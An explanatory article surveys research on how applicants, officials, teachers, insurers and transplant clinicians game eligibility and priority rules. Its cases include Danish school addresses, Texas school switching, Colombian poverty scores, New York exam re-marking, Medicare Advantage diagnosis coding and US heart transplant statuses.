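School places often go to the children who live nearest, which gives families a reason to change their address. Danish pupils apply to up to five upper secondary schools by 1 March. Until 2011, regional committees decided who got into oversubscribed schools under vague instructions that applicants could not easily plan around. From 2012, the committees had to rank applicants by travel time from their registered address. A pupil could change that address online in minutes, perhaps to a family friend's home, although a false registration could bring a fine and affect the family's taxes and benefits.

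Bjerre-Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues (*Playing the system*, 2023) used population records to follow 147,903 applicants from before and after the reform. They compared areas where a closer address could help a pupil get into a popular school with areas where it made little difference. Before the reform, about 0.6% of applicants changed address between October and the deadline. The reform added 0.6 percentage points, doubling the rate. Most of the extra changes came in the month before the deadline. In some places the increase was more than five points, and at some schools over a tenth of a year group may have changed address to get in. Among applicants from the richer half of their area, the rate rose by over 160%.

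A second reform suggests that most of these pupils had not really moved. In 2018 the city of Copenhagen began to ask for evidence, such as a lease or receipts for moving costs, when a minor registered at a new address without a parent. The city put the change on hold until it had an answer, so a late attempt could miss the school deadline. It did not penalize families whose evidence fell short. The extra address changes in the city almost disappeared, whereas real moves by families who wanted to be near a good school would probably have continued.

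Popular schools have a fixed number of places, so each pupil admitted with a false address could take a place from another. Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues reconstructed the admission procedure and ran it again without the suspicious moves. Of the pupils who had missed their first choice, 26% would have been offered a place there. These pupils had classmates whose average grades were 0.2 standard deviations lower, and they came disproportionately from poorer families. The average rise in address changes was small, but it probably did this much harm because the changes clustered around the most popular schools, which are the ones that turn pupils away.

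In a survey of applicants in 2020 and 2021, 13% said they had considered changing address to improve their chances and 4% said they had done it. Only 15 to 20% of those contacted replied, so these shares are rough, but they suggest that pupils knew how the rule worked.

Economists who design school admission systems try to stop pupils from gaining by misstating which schools they prefer. Deferred acceptance, a standard procedure, achieves this, but Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues prove that it still gives pupils a reason to falsify the facts that set their priority, such as where they live.

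### Choosing a weaker school

Texas gave families a reason to send their children to weaker high schools. After a federal court ruling ended affirmative action at the state's public universities, the legislature guaranteed a place at any of them, starting in 1998, to every student in the top tenth of their high school class. Schools with many poor and minority students would then send as large a share of their classes as any other school. But a student who would narrowly miss the top tenth at a strong school could get the guarantee by attending a weaker one.

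In *Jockeying for Position*, Cullen, Long and Reback followed six successive year groups from eighth grade (about age 14) to tenth, three from before the rule and three from after. They used earlier test scores to estimate each student's chance of reaching the top tenth at every high school in the district. They counted a student as having an opportunity if this chance varied by at least 20 percentage points among nearby schools. They then tested whether these students became more likely after the rule to choose the schools where they would rank higher.

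Few students changed schools because of the rule. A little over 140 in each year group did so, or 1.1% of those with the opportunity. Among students who were also likely to apply to one of the two most selective state universities, the share was 5.2%. The working-paper version, Cullen, Long and Reback (2011), reported a figure of "as many as 25 percent", which still circulates. In the later version, a figure of about a quarter compares the number of students who switched with the number who would have applied and been rejected. Cullen and colleagues warn against reading it as a response rate, because students choosing a high school don't yet know whether a university will reject them.

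Students who switched typically chose a school where the statewide rank needed to reach the top tenth was 19 percentile points lower than at the school they gave up, and where the poverty rate was 22 percentage points higher. Switching often meant staying with classmates at the neighbourhood high school instead of going to a selective magnet school, which takes pupils from across a district.

Nobody lied, since the student really did attend the school on her record. Switching schools still counts as gaming if the true criterion is academic merit, because she rose in the class ranking without learning any more. The guarantee was also meant to keep the universities open to minority students, and switching worked slightly against that purpose. About 20% of the white students who switched took a top-tenth place from a Black or Hispanic student. Minority students were more likely to switch, but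 on average they did not displace white students, since they mostly moved to schools where the other strong candidates also belonged to minorities. However, a school that gained an able student may have become a better place for her classmates to learn. So few students switched that both effects were negligible across the state.

Several factors limited how many students changed schools to qualify for the guarantee. Before the rule, the two most selective universities had rejected only 2 or 3% of applicants from the top tenth of their class, so the guarantee initially added little for many strong students. Most students had no suitable school nearby. High schools usually required newcomers to attend for some time before they could qualify, which stopped students from transferring in the final year just to get the guarantee. Cullen and colleagues regard their estimates as lower bounds, partly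 because they could not observe families who planned ahead and moved before eighth grade.

### Why the responses differ

These responses can't be directly compared in size, because they come from different groups. The 20-point jump in Georgia applies to families at a cut-off, the 0.6-point rise in Denmark averages over applicants with strong and weak reasons to respond, and the 5.2% in Texas covers only students with both a motive and an opportunity. Comparisons within a programme are more informative, since most other things stay the same.

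Georgia offers the clearest one for stakes. The payment also fell at scores of 57,000 and 60,000, by 10 lari a member, and families did not bunch at either point. McConnell and Millán-Quijano model the decision as a gamble. A family asks for a new interview if

p(1 − q)·G − q·L > C

where p is the chance that the interview lowers the score enough, q is the chance of a suspension, G is the gain from a higher payment, L is the loss from a suspension and C is the trouble of asking. (They write the gain and loss in terms of well-being, but money will do for an example.) Take a family of two adults and two children on the 2019 schedule, a 45% chance of success and, as an assumption, a 10% chance of suspension. Just above 65,000 the family could gain 120 lari a month and stood to lose its 100 lari of child payments, so over a year the gamble was worth about 54 − 10 = 44 lari a month. Just above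 57,000 it could gain only 40 lari and stood to lose 260, so the gamble was worth 18 − 26 = −8 lari. The same penalty can therefore deter families at one cut-off and hardly matter at another, because families with more to gain may also have less to lose.

To game a rule, people also need some idea of what it rewards. Everyone in Vietnam could look up the income cut-off, and Danish applicants knew that a closer address would help. Indonesia's formula was secret and used dozens of traits, which Banerjee and colleagues suspect is one reason they found no effect on purchases. They would expect more distortion in the early programmes of GiveDirectly, a charity that gave cash to households with thatched roofs, but they did not test this.

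Secret weights give limited protection, however. Georgian families did not have the formula, but they knew what the agency was paying them and could guess that a cow made them look richer. The formula can also become public, as Colombia's formula for the poverty score did. And secrecy deters real changes in how people live more than it deters lies, because a lie takes so little effort that it is worth telling in case the item counts.

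Checks matter most where an applicant can easily alter a proxy. Copenhagen stopped most false addresses by asking for documents, without adding a penalty. Interviewers in Indonesia and Georgia could see rooms, walls and land, and families' answers about these changed little or not at all. Checks will do less against applicants who actually change their circumstances. No document could have exposed the students in Texas, because they were attending the schools they said they were.

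Applicants rarely changed how they lived, wherever researchers could measure it. Indonesians kept buying televisions and Vietnamese earners kept working. An earlier analysis of seven trials of government cash transfers, cited by Banerjee and colleagues, also found no systematic evidence that recipients worked less. The Texas students are the main exception, though some gave up much more than others. A student who had never much wanted the long bus ride to a magnet school may have found it easy to stay at the neighbourhood school with friends.

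## Officials and insurers who change the record

The people who keep the records are better placed to game a rule than applicants are. An applicant for cash aid can misstate only her own circumstances, and she often has to guess which answers count. A town official, an exam marker or an insurer handles thousands of cases and usually knows the exact rule. They can improve a person's score without any change in that person's circumstances, and perhaps without the person knowing.

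### Mayors and the Colombian poverty score

In the early 1990s Colombia's government began using a proxy means test called SISBEN, from the Spanish for "system of beneficiary selection", to direct social spending to the poor. Interviewers went door to door asking about housing, utilities, schooling, income and household members, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family that scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance and, in later years, school subsidies, housing improvements and food for elderly members. The national government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality decided when to hold the interviews and processed the answers itself.

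*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examines the records of about 18 million people in urban Colombia whom municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003. In the early years, local politicians timed interviews around mayoral elections, because many Colombians believed that an interview was enough to get the benefits. The number of interviews rose sharply around these elections, most visibly before the one in 1997. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party's candidate or their own later careers. These interviews did not make the scores less accurate.

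Sometime after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation, which it also distributed as a pamphlet. From 1998, far more families scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap widened over the following years. By then people had begun to understand that they needed a low score as well as an interview. In the published version of their study, Camacho and Conover (2011) call the timing of the interviews strategic and the gap at 47 corrupt.

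Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers to find out how officials had lowered them. Most of the results matched the recorded scores, so whoever changed the records had usually altered the answers and let the program calculate the score. Four municipalities, however, had entered whole-number scores that the formula could not produce, all of them below the cut-off.

Camacho and Conover also looked for families whose answers were almost identical to those of another family in the same municipality and month. In the places and months where this was most common, they identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of people in a 1993 national household survey. 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different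 neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31, the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

Families lied too, and some reportedly hid their possessions or borrowed children for the interview. But lying by families who did not know the formula would have lowered scores in general, and is unlikely to have produced a sharp jump at 47 just after officials learned how to calculate the score. The 1999 recession does not explain the jump either. Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which nobody used to award benefits, and found no jump at 47.

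If mayors were buying votes, they should have cheated more when elections were closer. Camacho and Conover tested this by following municipalities over successive elections. When the previous mayoral race had been closer by about 18 percentage points (one standard deviation), the jump at 47 was 0.18 standard deviations larger in the six months before the next election. The effect is modest, but it does not appear in interviews from earlier months, which supports the idea that elections were the motive. The jump was also slightly smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation, where mayors probably ran a greater risk of exposure, but this evidence is weaker because such places differ in many other ways.

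By a rough calculation, officials lowered the scores of three million people, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. Camacho and Conover put the cost at about 7% of the health and social security budget. They also ask whether this was necessarily bad, since nobody's score was raised and some of those who gained may have been poor by any sensible measure. But it would have been a bad way to correct a faulty formula, because it made a family's chance of help depend on how much its mayor needed votes. The manipulation also undermined the comparison between people just above and just below a cut-off, which was why Campbell had favoured strict cut-offs. Families just below 47 now included many whom an official had moved there, so researchers could no longer treat the two groups as alike without first testing for a jump in the number of cases at the cut-off.

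In 2003 the government introduced a second version of SISBEN, with a new questionnaire and a formula that it kept secret. It also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in some municipalities. Secrecy should make it much harder for an official to aim for a score just below a cut-off, but Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documents manipulation by individuals under the second version.

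### Teachers who marked their own school's exams

New York's public high school students take state exams, called Regents exams, in five core subjects, each scored from 0 to 100. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, covers a period when students at first needed 55 in every core subject for the lowest diploma and 65 for a more prestigious one. The state then phased out the lower diploma for most students, who from then on needed 65. Teachers at the student's own school marked the exams, including the essays. If a maths or science exam scored between 60 and 64, state rules required other teachers to mark its open questions again, and principals could order the same for exams between 50 and 54.

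Dee and colleagues analysed 1.6 million exam papers from New York City between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks of 55 and 65, and used it to estimate how many papers would have received each score near the pass marks without teachers' intervention. Far fewer papers than estimated fell just below a pass mark, and a similar number of extra papers appeared at or slightly above it. The estimates imply that teachers raised the scores of about 44% of the papers that would have narrowly failed, or 6% of all papers. Students could not have aimed for these scores, because only the markers had the chart that converted raw marks into final ones.

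Some of these changes might have been legitimate, because marking a paper a second time can correct an honest mistake. The scoring of the English exam makes it possible to check. One extra essay mark usually added four points to the final score, so a paper on 61 to 64 needed one more mark to pass and a paper on 60 needed two. If teachers had simply been correcting errors, they would have raised some papers from 60 to 64, partly filling the gap left by papers that moved up from 64. Dee and colleagues found no sign of this. Teachers seem to have added a mark only when it would get the student through.

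The practice was common throughout the city. At a school near the bottom of the range (the 10th percentile), teachers raised about 24% of narrowly failing papers to a pass, and at one near the top (the 90th), about 56%. A school's rate in a subject stayed much the same over the years if the same teachers stayed, but hardly persisted if the staff changed completely. Within schools, teachers were less likely to do this for students with poor behaviour records.

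The obvious explanation is that teachers and schools wanted better results for their own sake. Dee and colleagues looked for this in several ways and did not find it:

- Teachers raised about 60% of narrowly failing papers in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city governments began to judge schools by these exams, and about 42% in 2008 to 2010.
- Schools that had received a D or F from the city did it about as often as schools with an A or B.
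- In an experiment that tied bonuses for school staff partly to exam results, schools that could earn the bonus raised 41% of such papers, and the comparison schools 44%.

Teachers also raised marks on optional exams in subjects such as physics, which students did not need to graduate. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers mainly wanted to spare students the consequences of barely failing, and that raising marks for this reason had become a cultural norm. Incentives do affect other teachers. Dee and colleagues cite earlier work by Jacob and Levitt, who found that cheating occurred in about 5% of Chicago elementary classrooms and responded strongly to small changes in the rewards.

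In February 2011 the Wall Street Journal reported on the suspicious scores. That May the state told schools to stop re-scoring papers just below the pass mark, and it later decided that teachers should no longer mark their own students' exams. New York City tested central marking at some schools in 2012 and extended it to all schools by 2013. The table shows the estimated share of papers just below 65 that teachers raised. The 2010 figures are higher than the 44% above because the 44% is an average that also covers the pass mark of 55 and earlier years, when 65 mattered less.

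| June exams | Marking rules | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Local marking, with re-scoring | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Local marking, no re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Central marking everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The ban on re-scoring removed most of the manipulation, and central marking removed the rest. Because the ban came first, nobody knows whether central marking would have been enough by itself.

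Dee and colleagues also used these reforms to estimate how the extra marks had affected students, by comparing how outcomes changed for students who scored near 65 and for students who scored higher. A raised mark increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but reduced the chance of completing the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10 points. After the reforms, most students who narrowly failed retook the exam, and some then scored well above the pass mark. The extra marks seem to have kept some weaker students from dropping out, but also to have led some stronger students to miss a second attempt at algebra that they would have needed for later courses.

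### How Medicare pays insurers for diagnoses

People on Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, can choose between traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. About 34.9 million people, or 55% of those eligible, had a Medicare Advantage plan in 2025. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects payments to these plans of $615 billion in 2026.

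If the government paid the same amount for everyone, insurers would do best by attracting healthy members. It therefore gives each member a risk score, based on age, sex, diagnoses and a few other facts, which is meant to track the expected cost of care. The agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), estimates the weight of each diagnosis from the records of people in traditional Medicare. The payment for a member is then roughly

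base rate × (sum of weights ÷ normalisation factor) × (1 − 0.059)

The normalisation factor keeps the average score at 1 over time. The last term is a 5.9% cut, the legal minimum, which CMS makes because it knows insurers record more diagnoses.

*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives a hypothetical example. A 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure has weights totalling 1.034. With a base rate of $12,000 and a normalisation factor of 1.067, his insurer receives $10,943 for the year. If someone reviews his medical file and adds a diagnosis of morbid obesity, his weights total 1.220 and the insurer receives $12,911. The second payment is 18% higher, although the man's health is the same in both cases.

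Doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to record every condition, because Medicare mostly pays them for procedures. Insurers look for the diagnoses that doctors leave out. In a chart review, staff search medical files for conditions the doctor did not report on the bill, and some insurers use AI to pick the files most likely to raise revenue. Insurers also arrange health risk assessments, in which someone asks members about their health, often at home. Some insurers pay doctors for each form they complete or each diagnosis they confirm.

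MedPAC counted 9.0 million diagnoses that appeared in a chart review in 2022 but in no record of a visit or hospital stay that year. They brought insurers about $24 billion in 2023. Diagnoses that appeared only in health risk assessments brought in $15 billion. Allowing for overlap, the two sources were worth about $34 billion, or 8% of all payments to the plans.

Insurers can use part of this money to attract members. MedPAC gives the example of three plans with identical members, each of whom costs $900 a month. The first plan, which has a middling quality rating and records few diagnoses, can offer $15 a month in extra benefits, such as dental care. The second has the highest quality rating and can offer $49. The third has the same rating as the first but records enough diagnoses to raise its average score from 0.97 to 1.03, and it can offer $52. A plan can therefore gain more by recording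 more diagnoses than by earning the top quality rating.

### How much the extra diagnoses cost

Upcoding means recording more diagnoses, or more severe ones, than a neutral recorder would. It is difficult to measure because people choose their plans, and those who choose private ones may differ in health. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, therefore used county data. When people within a county move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the county's overall health doesn't change, so a rise in its average risk score points to a change in recording. Geruso and Layton estimate that members of private plans have risk scores 6 to 16% higher than they would have in traditional Medicare. A summary of an earlier version, UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), reports that physician-owned insurers had the highest scores.

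Ownership may matter because it gives the doctor who records the diagnosis a share in the payment. MedPAC cites a 2025 working paper by Meyers and colleagues on doctors who joined corporate primary care practices, many of which receive a share of the insurer's payment. Two years after the doctors joined, their Medicare Advantage patients' risk scores had risen by 25%. The patients did not use more care, and scores based on their prescriptions did not rise.

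MedPAC compares people in the two parts of Medicare who have the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status, and assumes that these groups are equally ill on average. By this method, it estimates that private plans' scores were 17% too high in 2023 and 14% in 2024. It projects that the excess will fall to 12% in 2025 and 10% in 2026, mainly because CMS has phased in a formula that removes or shrinks the weights of some diagnoses that insurers recorded especially often. After the 5.9% cut, a score that is 10% too high is still about 4% too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04). The extra cost to Medicare is $28 billion for 2025 and $22 billion for 2026.

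Some sources still cite older, larger figures. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives $40 billion for 2025, which was MedPAC's projection a year earlier. MedPAC lowered that projection after the new formula reduced scores by more than expected and the underlying growth in recorded diagnoses slowed. People also sometimes confuse the cost of coding with the $76 billion by which MedPAC expects Medicare to overspend on private plans in 2026. Most of that $76 billion arises because people who cost less than their scores predict tend to choose private plans, which would happen even if every insurer recorded diagnoses exactly as traditional Medicare does.

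Risk scores also vary widely between insurers. Among the ten largest, scores in 2024 ranged from about 8% below the level in traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. CMS applies the same 5.9% cut to all of them, so an insurer that records no more diagnoses than traditional Medicare loses money, while those that record the most keep most of their gain.

Insurers' representatives dispute the size of the problem. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for an industry-backed advocacy group, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the difference at only 1.5 to 2%. According to KFF, that figure estimates what the difference would have been in 2022 if the new formula had already been in force. Under the formula Medicare actually used that year, the CMS analysts found a difference of 10%. Because the recording of diagnoses tends to grow over time, 1.5 to 2% in 2022 is consistent with 4% in 2026.

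*CMS effectively rebuts MedPAC estimates on coding intensity in Medicare* (2025), from the insurers' association AHIP, argues less convincingly that CMS rejected MedPAC's figures by keeping the cut at 5.9%. CMS has never gone above the legal minimum, whatever the estimates were, so its decision is weak evidence about the true number. But AHIP was right to doubt the estimate it criticised, which put private plans' scores for 2025 at 16% too high. MedPAC has since reduced this to 12%.

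### Whether the extra diagnoses are real

Insurers also reply that more complete coding records real illness. A doctor in traditional Medicare who treats a broken wrist may not record that the patient has diabetes, and an insurer that adds the diabetes makes the record more accurate. MedPAC accepts that this accounts for part of the difference.

Medicare can overpay an insurer even when every diagnosis the insurer records is true. Imagine 100 people in traditional Medicare. Eighty of them cost $8,000 a year each, and the other 20 have a disease that raises their cost to $12,000, so together they cost $880,000. Their doctors record the disease in only ten of the 20. The ten with the diagnosis cost $12,000 each, and the remaining 90 cost $8,444 on average, because ten of them have the disease without a record of it. Medicare would set its payments to insurers at these two levels. An insurer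 with 100 identical members who records all 20 cases would then receive 20 × $12,000 + 80 × $8,444, or about $915,600, which is 4% more than its members would cost in traditional Medicare.

Insurers who record conditions this way are gaming the criteria without falsifying anything. Payment is meant to reflect the expected cost of a member's care, and writing down a condition she already has does not change that cost. CMS could remove the overpayment by calculating the weights from records as complete as the insurers' own.

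The evidence on whether the diagnoses are true is mixed. MedPAC describes a 2025 study in which Oseran and colleagues used laboratory tests and medical records to compare people in private Medicare plans with people in traditional Medicare. Diabetes was more common in private plans, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. In insurers' payment records, however, obesity is 96% more common than in traditional Medicare, and one stage of kidney disease is 56% more common. This is good evidence that members of private plans are not much sicker, but it cannot show that the insurers' diagnoses are false, because doctors in traditional Medicare may be leaving out many real cases.

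MedPAC found that private plans recorded diabetes with complications far more often than traditional Medicare did, but diabetes without complications less often. This pattern is harder to explain by thoroughness alone, because more thorough recording should find more mild cases as well as more severe ones. The plans that recorded the most diagnoses reported acute complications among their members at twice the rate for similar people in traditional Medicare. CMS has since given all three levels of diabetes the same payment weight.

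Audits test the diagnoses more directly. Medicare requires each diagnosis to come from a hospital stay or a visit to a health professional and to be supported by the patient's medical record. When CMS audited payments for 2007, it found it had overpaid most of the audited contracts by well over 10%. Preliminary results from 90 audits between 2011 and 2013 showed net overpayments in 71. Insurers are therefore paid for some diagnoses that lack the required evidence, but it is unknown how much of the extra coding this explains, because traditional Medicare's records contain unsupported diagnoses too.

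The audits have recovered little money. For 2007, CMS reclaimed $13.7 million from 37 contracts, because it asked for repayment only for the 7,437 members in its samples. It did not audit payments for 2008 through 2010. A 2023 rule allowed CMS to apply the error rate in a sample to a larger group of members, and in May 2025 it announced that it would audit every contract. It then selected 355 contracts for audits of 2019 payments, up from 58 for 2018. But the insurer Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule.

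The dispute was about an allowance for errors in traditional Medicare's own records. CMS announced the allowance in 2012 and later dropped it. The court found that CMS had changed its reasons for dropping it without giving insurers a proper chance to respond. CMS has appealed, and as of March 2026 it was unclear how much it could recover.

Lawsuits against insurers also allege deliberate abuse. The suits, including one that the federal government brought against Anthem in 2020, allege that companies used chart reviews to find new diagnoses but not to check the ones they had already submitted. A one-sided search would inflate scores even if reviewers invented nothing, much as re-scoring only the papers just below a pass mark raises the number of passes. Some suits allege that an insurer knew its diagnoses had no support. Kaur and colleagues cite a 2026 Justice Department publication on insurers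 that report more diagnoses, or more severe ones, to increase their payments.

From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that the insurer has not linked to a particular visit, and it expects this to reduce payments by 1.5%. Such diagnoses raised average risk scores by 1.8% in 2021, according to comments on the plan from Brookings (2026), a think tank. CMS therefore seems to assume that insurers will recover only a few of the lost diagnoses, for instance by linking them to visits. That may be optimistic, since KFF found that insurers had linked about two-thirds of the diagnoses they added through chart reviews in 2022.

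### Who gains, who pays and who checks

Colombian mayors stood to gain votes, and insurers stood to gain revenue. New York's teachers fit this pattern less well, because neither money nor pressure on their schools seems to have motivated them. Their reward was probably the relief of not failing a student they knew. In the best-response model, a small reward is enough if manipulation is easy, and adding a mark to an essay took a teacher almost no effort.

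Officials and insurers also have an advantage over applicants because they can use the same method for many people. A family that works out a poverty formula can use it once, but the official who entered 45,000 people with a score of 31 needed to find only one suitable set of answers for all of them. An insurer can spread the cost of a chart review programme over millions of members.

Most of the harm falls on people who have no part in the record. In Colombia, the national budget covered the extra beneficiaries with money that could have helped the poor in other ways. In the United States, taxpayers and everyone who pays a Medicare premium share the cost, including people in traditional Medicare who get none of the extra benefits. MedPAC estimates that overspending on private plans adds about $175 a year to each person's premiums. If coding's share of that increase matches its share of the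 overspending, it adds roughly $50. The New York case is less clear-cut, because some of the students whom teachers meant to help missed advanced courses as a result.

The people whose records change have little reason to complain. The Colombian family got health insurance, the student passed, and the Medicare member may have better dental cover. Outsiders therefore have to find the problem. In all three cases, the safeguards relied heavily on those who made the records. Colombian municipalities entered the data and ran the national scoring program on it, New York teachers re-marked papers for their own schools, and insurers sign a statement that their diagnoses are accurate. New York solved its problem by sending the papers to teachers at other schools. Medicare cannot easily do the same, because a diagnosis has to come from someone who has seen the patient, and insurers pay those doctors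 and increasingly own their practices.

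## Clinicians who change treatment to raise a patient's transplant priority

Transplant doctors can raise a patient's priority by giving him a therapy that counts as a sign of urgency on the waiting list. This goes further than an insurer adding a diagnosis to a member's file, which doesn't change her treatment. The patient's record is accurate because he received the therapy, but he may be in no more danger than before.

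The best-documented example is heart transplantation in the United States. There were a record 4,636 heart transplants in 2024, but more adults joined the waiting list that year than left it (Colvin, Smith and colleagues, *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*).

### The 2018 heart rule

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the order in which American hospitals receive offers of donated hearts. Until October 2018, it sorted adult patients into three tiers. *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack and Messick, 2023) says that too many patients had reached the top tier, although some were far more likely than others to die while waiting. The OPTN therefore replaced the three tiers with six statuses, with Status 1 the most urgent.

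The rule is meant to rank patients by medical urgency, which is the risk of dying soon without a transplant. It measures that risk largely by what doctors are doing to keep the patient alive. The table lists the main kinds of patient in the first four statuses, with each status's share of adult candidates from Colvin and colleagues.

| Status | Typical patient | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On a machine that pumps and oxygenates the blood outside the body (ECMO) | 4.2% | 9.3% |
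| 2 | In hospital with a balloon pump or another temporary heart pump | 20.2% | 31.0% |
| 3 | On strong intravenous heart drugs, with close monitoring | 11.7% | 7.2% |
| 4 | Stable with a long-term implanted pump | 31.9% | 25.8% |

Status 5 is for patients who need another organ as well as a heart, and Status 6 is for most of the rest.

A balloon pump is a catheter in the aorta, the body's main artery, with a balloon that inflates and deflates to help the heart move blood. Under the old rule, patients on strong heart drugs could share the top tier with patients on a balloon pump. The new rule put patients with a pump one status above those on the drugs, but only if they were in cardiogenic shock, meaning the heart suddenly cannot supply enough blood. The hospital had to document the shock with measurements such as a systolic blood pressure below 90.

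Doctors could help a patient get a heart much sooner by getting him into Status 2. In 2024, Status 2 patients received hearts at a rate of 1,003 per 100 patient-years of waiting, about 14 times the rate in Status 6. Using a balloon pump to raise a patient's status was fairly easy, because the pump is cheap and simple to insert compared with other heart devices. According to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review of the treatments that keep patients alive until a transplant, surgeons can insert the pump through an artery near the shoulder, which lets the patient walk and exercise. The pump's risks include bleeding and a reduced blood supply to the abdominal organs.

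### More balloon pumps

During two rounds of public comment before 2018, commenters warned the OPTN that hospitals would use balloon pumps to get patients a higher status. The committee in charge found that balloon-pump patients died at rates comparable to those of other patients who would be placed in Status 2, so it kept the pump in that status with stricter entry criteria. It was relying on a pattern from before the new rule, which is the mistake Lucas described. In 2018 the OPTN's own ethics committee pointed out that a doctor could raise a patient's priority with more advanced treatment "even in the absence of true medical necessity".

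Statuses 1 and 2 together held about 24% of adult heart transplant candidates in 2019 and about 40% in 2024. Huckaby and colleagues found that the share of heart recipients who had been on a balloon pump rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, and call changing treatment to raise a patient's priority "the device game".

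The increase in balloon pumps is a concern because the patients who got them seem to have been less ill than the rule assumed. By October 2022, the OPTN's monitoring showed that balloon-pump patients were dying on the waiting list at a rate closer to that of Status 3 patients than Status 2 patients. Carmack and Messick also cite a study by Hanff and colleagues of 3,638 Status 2 candidates, 46% of whom had qualified with a balloon pump. Those with balloon pumps were less likely to die waiting than those with surgically implanted devices. The pump had been a reasonable sign of urgency before 2018 but became a worse one after the OPTN gave patients with pumps higher priority.

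Some of the new pump patients had probably switched from drugs. The share of candidates in Status 3 fell as the share in Status 2 rose, and a commentary that Carmack and Messick quote suggests that doctors could previously have managed some of the balloon-pump patients with low doses of heart drugs.

*Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients* examines people with rarer heart diseases, namely stiff or thickened heart muscle and heart defects from birth. These patients generally benefit little from the devices that raise priority under the rule, and the OPTN had created special exceptions for them. They tended to join the list in Status 4 but to be in Status 2 by the time of transplant, apparently because doctors gave them balloon pumps instead of using those exceptions. Medical benefit alone does not easily explain this, although a doctor might reasonably have tried a pump on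 a patient who was getting worse.

University of Michigan's *Does the new heart transplant allocation policy encourage gaming by providers?* reports that the use of some temporary pumps rose as much as fivefold after the new rule, and rose more among men than among women. Jessica Golbus, who led the research, said this "may reflect gaming of the system". Balloon pump use peaked at 952 recipients in 2021 and fell to 791 in 2024. By then, 1,103 recipients had an Impella, a small pump that doctors thread into the heart through an artery and that also qualifies a patient for Status 2. Part of the growth in Impella use is an artefact, because the national database had previously counted one common model under other headings. But hospitals that preferred a newer device to the balloon pump could get the same priority with it.

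Patients are also crowding into a high-priority tier again. In 2024, 54.9% of adult heart recipients were in Status 2 at the time of their transplant, and Colvin and colleagues compare the trends in Status 2 to earlier complaints about the old top tier. Transplants from Status 4, where most patients have a long-term implanted heart pump, fell from 737 in 2020 to 490 in 2024. A doctor who keeps a stable patient at home on such a pump may now be accepting a long wait for that patient.

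### Asking for an exception

A hospital can also raise a patient's status without giving any new treatment, by requesting an exception and arguing that the patient is as ill as those who meet the standard criteria. The six statuses were introduced partly to reduce the need for such requests, but the requests became more common. Golbus, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Increase in Exception and Extension Requests for Higher-Urgency Patients*, found that 38.5% of the patients transplanted from the top three statuses under the new rule had reached their status by exception.

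Exceptions have grown especially fast at Status 1. Narang, Cascino and colleagues (2026), in *Variability in Status 1 Exception Practices and Candidate Outcomes*, studied people joining the waiting list for a first heart-only transplant. Between 2018 and 2024, Status 1 exceptions rose from 2.3% to 9.8% of these listings, while all Status 1 listings rose from 7.1% to 14.4%, so exceptions account for the whole increase. Patients with an exception received hearts about as quickly as other Status 1 patients, but were 31% less likely to die or become too ill for a transplant before receiving one. According to July minutes from the OPTN (2025), exceptions made up more than 60% of Status 1 assignments and more than 50% of Status 2 assignments, with large differences between hospitals.

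Regional boards decide on the requests. Since 2018, each board has judged requests from other regions instead of its own (Martinez and Lindblad, 2024, *Five-Year Monitoring of Heart Allocation Proposal to Modify the Heart Allocation System*). A similar use of outsiders stopped teachers in New York's schools from raising marks, but the heart boards still approve nearly all requests. The outside teachers had the whole exam paper to mark, whereas board members see only what the hospital chooses to submit, and the quality of these submissions varies.

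The boards also often decide after the patient has already received a heart. A patient gets the higher status as soon as the hospital sends the request, and keeps it during the review and any appeal. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) followed 8,269 adults whose hospitals requested at least one exception between October 2018 and December 2023. The boards approved 96.9% of the 21,596 requests. Requests typically took three days to reach the board, and 2,087 patients (25%) received a heart before theirs arrived.

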